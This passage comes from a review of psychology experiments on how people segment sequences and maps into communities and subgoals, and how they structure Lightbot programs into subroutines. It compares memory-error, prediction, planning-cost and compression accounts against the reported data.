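where I is the identity matrix. With a very large β there are no errors and Â equals A. With β near zero, Â loses all resemblance to the real graph. Communities stand out in between.

The table gives the results for the 15-item graph with β = 0.30, a typical value for Lynn and colleagues' participants. "Inner" items link only to items in their own community.

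| Pair of items | True probability that one follows the other | Probability of getting there in two steps | Expected probability with β = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inner items of one community | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Inner and boundary item of one community | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Linked boundary items of different communities | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| The two boundary items of one community | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
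| Unlinked items of different communities | 0 | 0.06 at most | 0.04 at most |

Linked items in the same community share two or three neighbors, so several two-step paths connect them. The items on either side of a crossing share no neighbors. Small memory errors therefore strengthen the links inside a community much more than the links between communities. On average, someone with these expectations considers a transition inside a community about 1.6 times as likely as a crossing.

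The model fits many people but not everyone. Of 358 random-walk sequences, 40 were best described with no memory errors and 73 with no knowledge of the graph. The average β for the other 245 was 0.30. Across the random-walk sequences, the model predicted response times better than models in which people keep separate, accurate tallies of one-, two- and three-step transitions. On the Hamiltonian stretches, however, a model with only a one-step tally did better after accounting for the number of parameters.

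Lynn and colleagues also looked for the memory errors directly, in a separate experiment. People watched a series of letters and judged whether each matched the letter one, two or three places earlier. When they wrongly reported a match, the letter had often appeared close to the right place. The frequency of errors fell roughly exponentially with distance from that place, with β = 0.32, very near the estimate from response times. But among people who did both tasks, the two estimates of β correlated at only 0.28. This is some evidence that memory errors contribute to the slowing, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

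### Transitions that people never heard

The two boundary items of a community never follow one another. Yet according to the fourth row of the table, a person with blurred expectations should find that transition almost as likely as a crossing they have seen many times.

Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2023), in *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network*, tested a prediction of this kind with sounds. They played 727 French adults a stream of tones or syllables, about four per second, for 4.4 minutes. The order of the sounds followed a graph, in which a link between two sounds meant that one could follow the other. The sounds formed two communities of six, and in the full version of the graph, nearly every pair within a community was linked. In the sparse and very sparse versions, each sound had one or two fewer links, so some transitions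 within a community never occurred.

Participants then heard pairs of four-sound sequences and chose the one in each pair that fitted the stream better. One sequence always contained only familiar transitions within a community. The other had a middle transition that was either a familiar one between communities, a new one between communities, or a new one within a community. Someone who had learned only which sounds follow which should reject both types of new transition equally often.

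By the end of the experiment, people rejected new transitions between communities in all three versions of the graph, but they chose new transitions within a community about as often as those they had heard. In the sparse version, they found these new transitions more familiar than transitions between communities that they had heard. Benjamin and colleagues call the two effects completion, where people fill in missing links within a community, and pruning, where they discount real links between communities.

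Completion has better support than pruning. People clearly rejected familiar crossings only in the sparse version, and in the very sparse version the advantage of new transitions over crossings was marginal. Even the evidence for completion rests partly on the lack of a detectable difference, in a test that gave each person only four trials of new transitions within a community.

Participants also pressed a key at natural breaks, and pressed more often after the sequence crossed into a new community. A reviewer of *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences* objected that this could happen without any learning, because sounds from a new community have been repeated less recently. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this may affect their key-press results. They avoided Hamiltonian paths because such a path must visit every sound in a community before leaving, which makes its last few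 steps there completely predictable. The reviewer's objection does not apply to the choices between four-sound sequences, so those choices are the stronger evidence.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this bias helps people build a condensed representation. Someone could forget the individual sounds and remember only which community each belonged to and how often the stream switches. In the full graph, each sound has five equally likely successors, so describing the stream exactly takes 2.32 bits per sound. Only one step in 15 crosses between communities, so describing just the communities takes at most 0.35 bits per sound. They connect this saving to studies in which people remember compressible sequences better, including short patterns of tones. But they acknowledge that their familiarity measure does not show compression and their proposal still needs a formal test.

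### Prediction without compression

People could also arrive at the same boundaries just by learning to predict what comes next. In Schapiro and colleagues' graph, any two inner images of a community share three of their four possible successors, while the two images on either side of a crossing between communities share none. A learner who treats images as similar when they have similar successors will therefore group them by community, without trying to compress the sequence.

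*Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* demonstrates this in a simulated network of neurons whose connections change by a prediction-based rule. After the network was trained on a sequence with communities, its connection strengths reflected those communities. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports related evidence from people who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The activity of their neurons came to resemble the graph behind a sequence of images, but it also reflected the probability of upcoming images.

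Looking ahead can produce the same formula as memory errors. In reinforcement learning, the successor representation forecasts how often each state will come up, with less weight on the more distant future. Benjamin and colleagues point out that, apart from a constant, this is the same as Lynn and colleagues' model if each step counts e^(−β) times as much as the one before. Response times alone therefore can't distinguish misremembering the past from anticipating several steps ahead, which is why the separate memory experiment matters.

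Prediction and compression are the same thing when the predictions are accurate, since the best code uses fewer bits for likelier events. But the blurred expectations in the table are inaccurate. A code based on them would take about 2.63 bits per item on average, while the true probabilities allow 2 bits. So blurring would be a mistake if people wanted the shortest description of the sequence.

Grouping the images into communities shortens a description of the graph. There are 105 possible pairs of images, and specifying which 30 are linked takes about 87 bits. Labeling each image with its community takes about 24 bits, and listing the three missing links inside communities and the three links between them takes another 28, or 52 in total. Tomov and colleagues' theory involves this kind of compression, and people may well be doing it. But the experiments don't distinguish it from prediction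 or faulty memory, because all three would produce boundaries in the same places.

A better reply is that the blurring is itself a form of compression, since Lynn and colleagues derive it as the best trade-off between accuracy and complexity. On this view, people lose some detail so that memory takes less effort, much as they might simplify a policy. However, the complexity in the formula is the effort of being certain about *when* something happened. The formula has no term that favors a short list of communities or a small stock of subroutines, so the communities are a side effect of reducing that effort.

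An exponential pattern of errors can also arise without the trade-off. If a person's memory slips back one item with some fixed probability, then another with the same probability, and so on, the errors will follow exactly the same distribution without any optimization. The evidence for the trade-off would be stronger if paying people extra for accuracy raised their β, as the trade-off predicts. The fitted values also make it hard to take the model literally. With β = 0.30, a person correctly recalls the previous item only 26 percent of the time. The best fit to Benjamin and colleagues' data was about 0.05, which would mean 5 percent.

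### Watching and acting

In these experiments, a random walk determined each image, and no state was a goal or worth more than any other. Lynn and colleagues' participants pressed keys, but only the ones indicated on the screen, so their response times measure what they expected to see rather than how they would choose to act.

Unlike a subroutine, a community also has no policy to follow and no point at which it ends. Someone who watches films of people shopping and cooking might learn that shopping and cooking are separate episodes without learning how to make dinner. Tomov and colleagues accordingly list the event representations in Schapiro and colleagues' theory as unsuitable for planning.

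An observer trying to infer people's intentions risks mistaking a boundary they notice for a subgoal they pursue. For example, a shopper may notice the store's exit on every visit without ever planning around it. To find out whether people use such bottlenecks in planning, experimenters have to give them a destination to reach.

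## Experiments that ask people for their subgoals

Once people know a map, an experimenter can give them a destination and ask which place they would go through on the way. Solway and colleagues ran four related experiments. In two, they asked people to name a location, and in the other two they inferred subgoals from response times and routes.

### Bus stops and deliveries

In the first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations, each with exactly three neighbors. They never saw a map. For 40 to 55 minutes, a computer highlighted one location at a time and they picked out its neighbors. They then learned that they would make deliveries between random locations, with a reward for using the fewest steps. Before starting, they could choose a place for a bus stop, which they could jump to from anywhere during the deliveries.

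The town was laid out as the graph in which a single connection links two groups of five locations. After adjusting for chance, people's first choice was one of the two locations at the ends of that connection 4.4 times as often as one of the other eight. If the adjustment is per location, those two got about half of all first choices, compared with a fifth if people had chosen at random.

Every location had the same number of neighbors and came up about equally often in training, so people could find the bottleneck only from the pattern of connections. But a bus stop is most useful when it is close to everywhere else. From either end of the bottleneck, the other nine locations are 1.9 steps away on average, compared with 2.3 or 2.9 from any other location. Someone could therefore pick the best spot by judging distances, without dividing the town into parts.

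In the second experiment, which did not mention bus stops, ten people made deliveries in a town of 19 locations whose two halves met at a single location. They saw a map at regular intervals, which made this bottleneck easy to find, and the experiment tested whether they would use it in planning. On some trials they had to click on every location along a shortest route, in any order, and on others just one. When the route ran from one half to the other, they strongly tended to click on the bottleneck first in both kinds of trial.

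Solway and colleagues conclude that people think first of the bottleneck between the two halves and fill in the steps afterward. However, the bottleneck is also the safest answer, because every route between the halves passes through it. People found out after each trial whether they were right, so they could have learned to give this answer without planning.

The third experiment is harder to explain away. Twenty-one people saw a start, a goal and a third location, and said whether they would pass through the third location on the way. They answered 98 percent correctly. They were faster when the third location was the bottleneck than when it was one of the bottleneck's neighbors, whether the right answer was yes or no. A habit of saying yes to the bottleneck would have slowed down the correct "no" answers, but someone who first checks which half of the town the start and goal are in can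 accept or reject the bottleneck immediately. A statistical check also ruled out the possibility that people were faster only because the bottleneck came up more often.

In the fourth experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi problems with colored beads in place of disks. Some problems had two equally short solutions (six moves each in an example from Donnarumma and colleagues). The prediction was that people would prefer the one with fewer boundary crossings. Seventeen people mostly took the route with fewer crossings, and 7 mostly took the other. If nobody had a preference, a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would happen about 3 percent of the time. But each crossing moves the bead with the most restrictions, which stands in for the largest disk, so people may have preferred the route with one crossing just because it takes that bead straight to its destination.

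### The same map with different trips

All four experiments used graphs with obvious bottlenecks, where the theories mostly agree. Tomov and colleagues instead used a map with no bottlenecks and tried to create boundaries through practice. The map was a subway line with ten stations in a ring, numbered here from 1 to 10. People made 80 practice trips: 20 from station 1 to 3, 20 from 4 to 6, 20 from 10 to 7, and 20 between random stations.

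If people group stations that belong to the same trip, they should form three clusters: stations 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10. The test was a trip from 6 to 1, which takes five stops in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one boundary between clusters and the route through station 7 crosses two, so people should prefer to start toward 5. The computer ended the trip after the first move, so each person contributed one choice.

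In another version, the ring had only nine stations, which made the route through 7 one stop shorter, so people who still started toward 5 were taking the longer route. In a third version, practice trips did not favor any clusters, but the stations (now gold mines) within each cluster always gave the same number of points.

| What favored the clusters | Route through station 5 | Map on screen during the test | Started toward station 5 |
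| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice trips | Equally short | No | 58 of 87 (67%) |
| Practice trips | Equally short | Yes | 51 of 77 (66%) |
| Practice trips | One stop longer | No | 53 of 78 (68%) |
| Practice trips | One stop longer | Yes | 52 of 119 (44%) |
| Rewards | Equally short | Yes | 102 of 174 (59%) |

For comparison with the fourth row, among people who practiced only random trips with the map on screen, 21 of 90 went the long way after 20 trips and 22 of 88 after 80 trips. Practice that favored the clusters nearly doubled the share who made this mistake, even though they could see the whole ring. Most people still took the shorter route. Without the map, people who had practiced random trips did no better than chance, so many of them may not have learned the ring. Practice designed to create *helpful* clusters didn't significantly improve on random practice, with or without the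 map.

A purely topological account, which uses only the pattern of connections, can't explain any row of the table. All stations in a ring have the same number of neighbors and the same betweenness centrality, so the connections give no reason to put a boundary in one place rather than another. With nine stations, such an account would predict the shorter route.

These results don't show how far ahead people look. People might start toward station 5 because that move stays within their own cluster, without counting the boundaries farther along. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and another of their experiments, with 127 people, partly addresses it. The first set of practice trips grouped station 2 with 3 and station 4 with 5, and left 1 and 6 on their own. Both routes out of station 6 then crossed a boundary immediately, but the route through 7 crossed two in total and the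 route through 5 crossed three. By the end of this practice, 75 people started toward 7 (p = 0.05, on the edge of statistical significance), while the simulation predicted 92. A second set of practice trips, which favored the original clusters, then reversed the preference. So there is good evidence that practice changes the first move, but only modest evidence that people choose the route with the fewest boundaries.

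Response times in the same experiment provided some evidence. People were slower to move across a cluster boundary than to move within a cluster in the direction opposite to the practice trips. Tomov and colleagues compared these two types of move because people had practiced them about equally.

One experiment on rewards did use a map with communities. Thirty-two students saw a network of gold mines on paper, read that one mine had just yielded twice the usual amount, and chose which of two other mines to dig in next. Twenty-four picked the one in the same community as the rich mine. Topology is enough to explain this result, and Tomov and colleagues note that other theories predict it too. The ring in the last row of the table is the better test, although people in that experiment could see the points printed on the mines and may have grouped equal numbers by eye.

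The practice trips are also a problem for Solway and colleagues' theory, which is based on compressing behavior. The theory can take these trips as its data, but it would not obviously produce these clusters. A subroutine saves bits when several different trips share part of a route, whereas a person who repeats the trip from station 1 to station 3 twenty times has to specify the route only once. Tomov and colleagues' proposal that people compress the map fits the data more directly because their model assumes that trips usually stay within a cluster.

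### Subgoals on thirty maps

To compare the theories on less obvious cases, Correa and colleagues tested people on 30 graphs of eight locations, chosen at random from the 1,676 graphs that had at least ten trips of three or more moves. Each person learned one graph. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers analyzed the 806 whose routes met a standard for efficiency, which left 21 to 30 people per graph.

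The computer arranged the locations in random order around a circle, so the distance between two locations on the screen was unrelated to the number of moves between them. During a trip, people could see only the connections from their current location. They saw all the connections after every four trips. Each person made 60 trips. Half of these were only one move long, to keep the most useful locations from also being the most visited.

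People then answered three kinds of question, with all connections hidden:

- The implicit probe gave a start and a goal and asked for a location they would visit along the way. Each person answered this for ten trips.
- The explicit probe used the same ten trips and asked which location they would set as a subgoal. They could click on the goal if they would not use one.
- The teleportation question, asked once, was which location they would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again.

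Across all the graphs, how often people chose each location on the first probe correlated at 0.98 with how often they chose it on the second. Answers to the teleportation question correlated with each of these probes at only 0.58, perhaps partly because each person answered it just once. People who named subgoals more often on the explicit probe also took somewhat shorter routes (the correlation with route length was −0.29), but having learned the map well might explain both.

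Correa and colleagues measured how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did. Higher numbers in the table mean better predictions.

| Predictor | Explicit probe | Implicit probe | Teleportation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
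| Compression (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Hidden regions (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of visits during training | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighbors | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random search | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Correa and colleagues preregistered one of these comparisons, between planning cost with iterative deepening and the compression theory. Preregistration matters here because the planning theory can make very different predictions depending on the search algorithm. They committed to iterative deepening before the main experiment, and it outperformed the compression theory on all three probes. Betweenness centrality succeeded just as clearly, but it was not part of the preregistered comparison.

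Each number in the table is twice the gain in log likelihood over random choice, summed over all answers. The explicit probe had about 8,060 answers, and a random guess would match the person's answer one time in seven, or 14.3 percent. Converted to a geometric mean per answer, the totals give a probability of 20.2 percent for betweenness centrality, 19.7 percent for planning cost and 18.2 percent for compression. The differences are far too large to be chance, but none of the theories predicts individual answers very well.

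One reason is that the predictors gave each location a single score for the whole map. The trip a person was planning affected only which answers were excluded as not allowed. Someone going between two places at the edge of the map may have no reason to pass through its center, but the predictors would still give central locations higher scores.

### Was the comparison fair to compression?

As in their simulations, Correa and colleagues turned the compression theory's regions into subgoals by scoring every boundary location 1 and every other location 0. For the planning-cost theory, they gave each location a graded score equal to its value as the only subgoal.

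Suppose location X is the only link between two halves of a town and has three neighbors in each half. The best division must put X in one half. If X goes in the left half, then X and its three neighbors on the right are all on the boundary, so all four get a 1. This predictor could then give X a probability of only one in four, even if every person named X. Moving X to the right half might produce an equally good division, and averaging the two would make X stand out.

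A closer equivalent of the planning score would be the number of bits that someone saves, over all trips, by storing "go to this location" as a subroutine. Using that measure might raise the compression theory's score considerably or hardly at all. Even the crude version predicted people's explicit and implicit answers better than the number of visits or the number of neighbors did, although both of those are graded measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence for planning cost over the crude version of the compression theory, but weaker evidence against the idea that people choose subgoals that compress their behavior.

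### What people's answers measure

Betweenness centrality has a different advantage, because it measures how often a location is on shortest paths and the implicit probe asks for a location on a path. For example, suppose five places are in a row, A to E, and someone who never uses subgoals is asked about trips of three or more moves. If this person names a place between the start and the goal at random, the answer over the three possible trips (A to D, B to E and A to E) will be C 44 percent of the time, B or D 28 percent each, and A or E never. The most common answer is the place with the highest betweenness, even though the person was not aiming for it.

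Correa and colleagues compared each theory with a random choice among all the available locations. A random choice among only the locations on a shortest route would have been a stricter baseline, and would show how much of betweenness's success comes from the wording of the question. People could avoid naming a subgoal on the explicit probe, but they had already answered the implicit probe for the same trips.

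Two other results are less open to this objection. Betweenness also best predicted answers to the teleportation question, which doesn't involve a route. However, a good place to teleport to may just be one that is close to everything. Correa and colleagues also looked at which route people took during training when several were equally short. Betweenness again gave the best predictions, and iterative deepening did best among the theories based on planning effort or on dividing the map. People's routes also passed through the places they later named a little more often than chance.

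The instructions may have affected the answers too. During training, participants read on screen that setting subgoals might be helpful. Correa and colleagues think this could affect whether people used subgoals but probably not which ones they chose. The tutorial seems a bigger problem, because it explained "subgoal" with the example of a road trip with a subgoal at its midpoint. This could well have encouraged people to name locations in the middle of a route, which tend to have high betweenness.

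The maps also had only eight locations, so a person may be able to plan an entire trip without a subgoal and then name one because the experimenter asked. And 203 of the 806 people admitted drawing or photographing the map, though most said they looked at the copy only rarely or sometimes. The results were similar without these 203 people.

People moved more slowly at the locations they later named as subgoals, as they might if they stopped there to plan the next part of the trip. But Correa and colleagues did not preregister this analysis or design the experiment to measure response times. Their theory also does not predict when people plan.

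### How a preference for central places could arise

If people use betweenness as a shortcut for reducing the computation needed for planning, as Correa and colleagues suggest, it is unclear how people would estimate it. Calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations, which people are unlikely to do. Keeping track of visits would be easier, but visits predicted the answers much less well.

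Li and McClelland explain the preference differently, as a by-product of learning to take short routes. They trained neural networks to predict shortest paths, some of them on the same 30 graphs. The networks' preference for paths through central locations persisted when they added short filler trips like those in the human experiment. It also appeared in a version that received a list of connections and had to find routes through graphs it had never encountered.

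The preference was strongest early in training, when the networks sometimes put a central location into a route where it didn't belong. It weakened as they learned more of the correct routes. Li and McClelland predict that people's preference for central subgoals should also weaken once they know a map very well. This is useful because the computation needed for planning and the description length both depend on the map and the trips, and neither changes with practice alone.

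When Li and McClelland looked for something like a subgoal, the networks resembled people less closely than they had in their preference among routes. One type of network could fill in the locations on a route in any order, so the first one it filled in might count as its subgoal. It tended to start with locations of low betweenness and fill in the central ones later. Its predictions were more confident that central locations were on the route, but apparently not about where on the route they belonged. Still, a preference for central locations can develop in a system that calculates neither planning costs nor description lengths, so finding one in people is not strong evidence for either theory.

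### Where people look before they move

Eye movements can provide evidence about planning even when people aren't asked about their subgoals. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026), 34 people in virtual reality looked down on a map for 15 seconds and then had 30 seconds to steer a boat through the landscape. They had to collect two goals, but the map showed three or six places where the goals might be.

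The researchers compared where people looked with ten patterns predicted from different features of the map. They scored each pattern by how far people's gaze would have to shift to match it, so lower scores are better. The best pattern, with a score of 16.5, highlighted places where opening or blocking a passage would most change the distance to the goals from all over the map, which are much like bottlenecks. But a version that counted only the distance from the boat's starting point scored 23.8, among the worst. A pattern based on shortest paths and the number of goals visible from them did nearly as well as the best, at 17.5. People may also look at narrow gaps because they are dangerous, since hitting an obstacle ended the trial.

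Over the 15 seconds, people's eyes made shorter jumps and rested longer on each spot, and their gaze moved closer to the route they would eventually take. Gordon and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hierarchical planning, in which people settle the main points of a route before the details. But they say a flat search would also proceed from broad to fine, so the narrowing alone doesn't distinguish the two. People's gaze also tended to start far from the boat and move back toward it. This distinguishes them better, because the researchers expected a flat search to work forward from the start.

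The most successful third of participants were quicker than the least successful third to look at the first place from which they could work out where both goals were. Such a place could be a sensible subgoal because going there provides information, even if it is not a bottleneck and does not make the route easier to plan. The theories of Solway and colleagues and of Correa and colleagues do not allow for such a subgoal, since both assume that people already know where the goal is.

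## Experiments in which people write plans as programs

In a few experiments, people write a plan as a computer program, so researchers can see how they divided the task instead of inferring it from routes, response times or answers to questions. If someone defines a sequence of instructions as a subroutine and calls it three times, a researcher can see which instructions they grouped together and how often they used the group.

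Most of these experiments use Lightbot, a game that teaches children to program. Players have to make a robot switch on every light on a grid of blocks of different heights. They drag instructions into a main program: walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch on a light. In most versions, they can also define up to four subroutines, which can call one another or themselves. They can run the program whenever they like and watch the robot carry it out.

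In Lightbot, program length is the number of instructions the player writes, and the number of steps is how many actions the robot then takes. In one solution shown in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018), a program of 13 instructions makes the robot take 38 steps. Program length is a simple measure of description length in which every instruction counts equally. A longer sequence of steps can need a shorter program if it is more repetitive, so researchers can use Lightbot to test whether people try to reduce program length or the number of steps.

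### Shorter programs and longer walks

Sanborn and colleagues gave six puzzles to 164 people with no programming experience. In five of the puzzles, the best program does not produce the shortest route. The shortest route they found for puzzle 1 takes 46 steps, and storing its repeated parts as subroutines reduces it to 29 instructions. Another route takes 87 steps but repeats itself so much that it can be written in 22 instructions. So someone who finds the shortest route first and then compresses it uses seven more instructions than necessary.

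Each person worked under one of four conditions:

| Subroutines | What the instructions asked for | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | As few steps as possible | Higher for fewer steps |
| No | Only a solution | Fixed |
| Yes | As short a program as possible | Higher for shorter programs |
| Yes | Only a solution | Fixed |

People working without subroutines were good at finding short routes. Their solutions matched the shortest known route 61 percent of the time when their bonus depended on route length, and 55 percent of the time when it didn't.

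Across the six puzzles, people with subroutines wrote shorter programs than people without them, but their robots walked further. This was true even when the bonus was fixed. When the bonus rewarded short programs, the programs were even shorter and the walks even longer. Sanborn and colleagues conclude that people care more about a simple representation than about efficient action.

However, the robot did the walking, so extra steps only made the animation slightly longer, whereas each extra instruction required participants to drag the mouse again. They may have written shorter programs simply to save themselves effort. Someone who had to walk the 87 steps in person might well prefer the longer program.

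The results from people who had no subroutines and a fixed bonus don't have this problem, because a repetitive route gained them nothing and meant more dragging if it was longer. In puzzles 4, 5 and 6, the shortest route has almost no repetition. Sanborn and colleagues ran everyone's routes through a compression algorithm and measured the share of instructions it saved. On puzzles 5 and 6, people with a fixed bonus wrote more compressible routes than people whose bonus rewarded few steps. The researchers suggest that a repetitive route is easier to keep in mind while planning.

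This is a much weaker sign of the same preference. Puzzle 4 showed no difference (p = 0.76), and the other two results would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three puzzles. People with a fixed bonus also generally wrote longer routes. Since the shortest routes were almost impossible to compress, a careless detour could easily make a route more compressible. Comparing routes of the same length would be more convincing.

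### A model that favors reuse

In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa and colleagues gave ten Lightbot tasks to 171 people, none of whom had taken more than three college courses in programming. The game cleared all subroutines after each task. People earned $0.40 for writing the shortest program for a task and proportionally less for longer ones, and a counter on the screen showed the current length. Since this rewarded short programs, it isn't surprising that people wrote them. The more informative cases are those where people passed up a shorter program or chose between two of the same length.

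On one task, 59 people wrote the 13-instruction program from the first section, which takes the robot 18 steps and calls one subroutine three times. Only one person wrote a different 13-instruction program, which takes 15 steps and calls its subroutine twice. Program length can't explain this preference, and a preference for fewer steps would have favored the second program. On another task, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program, while 3 wrote a 15-instruction program that produces the same actions. The more popular program again used a single subroutine more often, even though it earned a smaller bonus.

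Correa and colleagues explain such cases with a bias toward reuse, in which every call to a subroutine makes another call to it more likely. Their model comes from linguistics, where researchers use grammar induction to model how people learn words and sentence structure at the same time. It generates a program one instruction at a time:

1. With probability p, the next instruction is a call to a subroutine. Otherwise it is one of the five basic actions, each equally likely.
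2. A call goes to existing subroutine k with probability nₖ/(n + α), where nₖ is the number of calls to k so far and n is the number of calls to all subroutines. With probability α/(n + α), the call creates a new subroutine, and the model generates its contents in the same way.
3. After each instruction, the subroutine or main program ends with some fixed probability.

Tomov and colleagues use the rule in step 2 to assign states to regions. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to programs that describe sequences.

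The two 13-instruction programs illustrate the bias. Each has nine instructions in the main program and four in the subroutine. The model assigns them different probabilities only because the popular program has a third call where the rare one has an ordinary action. Correa and colleagues illustrate the model with p = 1/2 and α = 1. With these values, a particular action has probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The third call has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because both earlier calls went to the same subroutine. The popular program is therefore about 3.3 times as probable as the rare one.

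This model is itself a kind of compression. In the best code for the model's probabilities, the popular program takes 46.1 bits and the rare one 47.9. Correa and colleagues find that people reuse subroutines more than MDL predicts, but their version of MDL uses a code in which every instruction has the same length. Their result is evidence that people don't minimize description length in that code, but people could still be minimizing it in a code that gives familiar subroutines fewer bits.

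### How well the models predict people's programs

Correa and colleagues fitted each model to all 1,668 completed programs. The table gives each model's BIC, which combines how badly the model fits with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the programs people wrote.

| Model | BIC | Probability of the person's program |
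| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 43,419 | 1 in 449,000 |
| Program length (MDL) | 33,582 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Number of steps | 31,769 | 1 in 13,600 |
| Program length and steps | 30,549 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Grammar induction | 26,987 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Grammar induction and steps | 25,680 | 1 in 2,200 |

Program length predicts people's programs far better than random choice does, and adding it to the number of steps improves the prediction. But the number of steps alone predicted people's programs better than length alone, despite the bonus for short programs. This fits poorly with the conclusion of Sanborn and colleagues, whose puzzles let people shorten their programs by an unusually large amount if they took a longer walk.

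When the saving is small, people may not look for it. On one task, ten people wrote a 13-instruction program that calls a subroutine three times and then sends the robot directly to the last light. A small detour would have let them call the subroutine a fourth time and write only 12 instructions. Nobody took the detour, although both MDL and the bias toward reuse favor it. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may first find a short route and then compress it, in which case they would never notice the repetition that a detour could create.

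The grammar-induction models clearly fit best. One of them was the best model on every task, and they also fit best among the 125 people with no programming experience. It is less clear that the bias toward reuse is the reason. The fitted values, p = 0.12 and α = 4.23, are quite different from the ones in the illustration. They give a particular action probability 0.176 and a third call to the same subroutine only 0.039, so the fitted model gives a higher probability to the program that one person wrote than to the one that 59 people wrote. Adding the number of steps increases the gap, because the rare program also has the shorter walk.

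The model's success may be due more to its other features than to its bias toward reuse. It penalizes subroutine calls and adds a further penalty for each new subroutine, so it gives low probabilities to intricate programs with many nested subroutines. MDL, by contrast, doesn't distinguish between programs of the same length. Correa and colleagues did not test a version that keeps these penalties but drops the bias toward reuse, so it is unclear from the scores how much the bias itself contributes.

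The 18-step program may also be popular for a simpler reason. Its subroutine moves the robot forward three squares and switches on a light, and the map repeats that pattern three times, so a person could spot it before planning a route. After adjusting for program length and number of steps, Correa and colleagues still found that people who wrote common programs finished sooner and tested their programs fewer times. They interpret this as a preference for hierarchies that make planning easier. But some programs may be common just because people find them first, in which case few people compared them with an alternative.

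### Subroutines that save nothing

Before comparing the models, Correa and colleagues rewrote 52 percent of the programs in a standard form to match them with computer-generated programs. Of the 1,668 programs, 461 (28 percent) had a subroutine that was called only once. The researchers replaced the call with the subroutine's contents, which makes any such program one instruction shorter and would have earned participants more money if they had done it themselves.

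One explanation is that these people found it helpful to treat part of the task as a unit. Someone might define "get up the steps" as a subroutine just as a writer puts a heading over a section that appears only once. If so, this would be direct evidence that people create subtasks without compressing anything, perhaps because a few instructions at a time are easier to plan or check.

A player might also have defined the subroutine hoping to reuse it, found that the rest of the map didn't allow this, and left it in. Others may have put instructions in a subroutine simply because the editor provided four empty boxes. The final programs can't distinguish these explanations, but the order of people's edits might. Someone who planned in units should define the subroutine and call it once from the beginning, whereas someone who hoped to reuse it should often have tried a second call that failed.

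People also missed savings in the opposite way in 221 programs, or 13 percent, by writing out instructions that they could have replaced with a call to a subroutine they already had. This suggests that many people did not search very hard for the shortest program, even with a counter on the screen and money at stake.

Correa and colleagues repeated the model comparison without rewriting any programs, and the grammar-induction models still fitted best:

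| Model | BIC with rewritten programs | BIC with original programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program length (MDL) | 33,582 | 36,869 |
| Number of steps | 31,769 | 33,337 |
| Grammar induction | 26,987 | 31,436 |
| Grammar induction and steps | 25,680 | 29,840 |

However, the fitted value of α in the grammar-induction model without steps rose from 4 to 68. After three calls, the next call has a 59 percent chance of creating a new subroutine with the lower value and a 96 percent chance with the higher one. Correa and colleagues suggest that subroutines called only once could explain the increase. The bias toward reuse therefore looks considerably stronger when the researchers remove many of the subroutines that people didn't reuse.

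An observer who looked for the shortest description of the robot's actions would miss these subroutines. In more than a quarter of the programs, the observer would miss at least one unit that the person had deliberately written. Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018), in *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, propose that people interpret someone's actions as the result of a likely program, and raise the possibility that criteria other than shortness affect which program they consider likely.

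### Written programs and private plans

A written program is only indirect evidence of what someone was thinking. Participants did not carry out the actions themselves, and they solved each task once instead of practicing it. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that an editor with reusable subroutines could encourage people to use subroutines more than they would in ordinary planning, even when this made the program longer.

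The finished program doesn't show how the person planned it, because two people could arrive at the same program in different ways. One might plan the route as a plain sequence of moves, then look for repeated parts only when writing it down. The other might think of a useful subroutine first and plan the route by looking for places to use it.

People's programs also differed widely, with 32 to 125 distinct solutions per task. Thirty-five percent of participants wrote the most common program on one task, but only 5 percent did on another. Some people consistently wrote short programs with many long subroutines, while others wrote long programs with few, short subroutines. A model fitted to everyone at once, like those in the tables, can therefore describe the average tendency but fit many individuals poorly.

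### Saving pieces for later puzzles

Lightbot cleared the subroutines after each task, so these experiments can't show which ones people would choose to keep. There is some evidence that people carry parts of a solution over from one task to the next. In *Bootstrapping in Geometric Puzzle Solving*, He, Zhao and Bramley trained people on puzzles whose best solutions shared a sequence of actions. These people outperformed a control group that trained on equally difficult puzzles without a shared sequence.

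*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes a task called Pattern Builder, in which people build their own library of pieces. They recreate patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining lines, squares and triangles with operations such as add, subtract, reflect and invert. To make a thick cross, for example, someone can add a horizontal line to its reflection, flip the result to make a thick vertical line, and add the two thick lines together. At any point, they can save what they have made, such as this cross, as a "helper" and use it as a single piece in later patterns.

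Thirty people solved 14 patterns, always in the same order, with 92 percent accuracy. They used helpers in 21 percent of their steps on the first pattern and 87 percent on the last. Seventeen also created new helpers in a free-play period at the end, when they had no pattern to copy.

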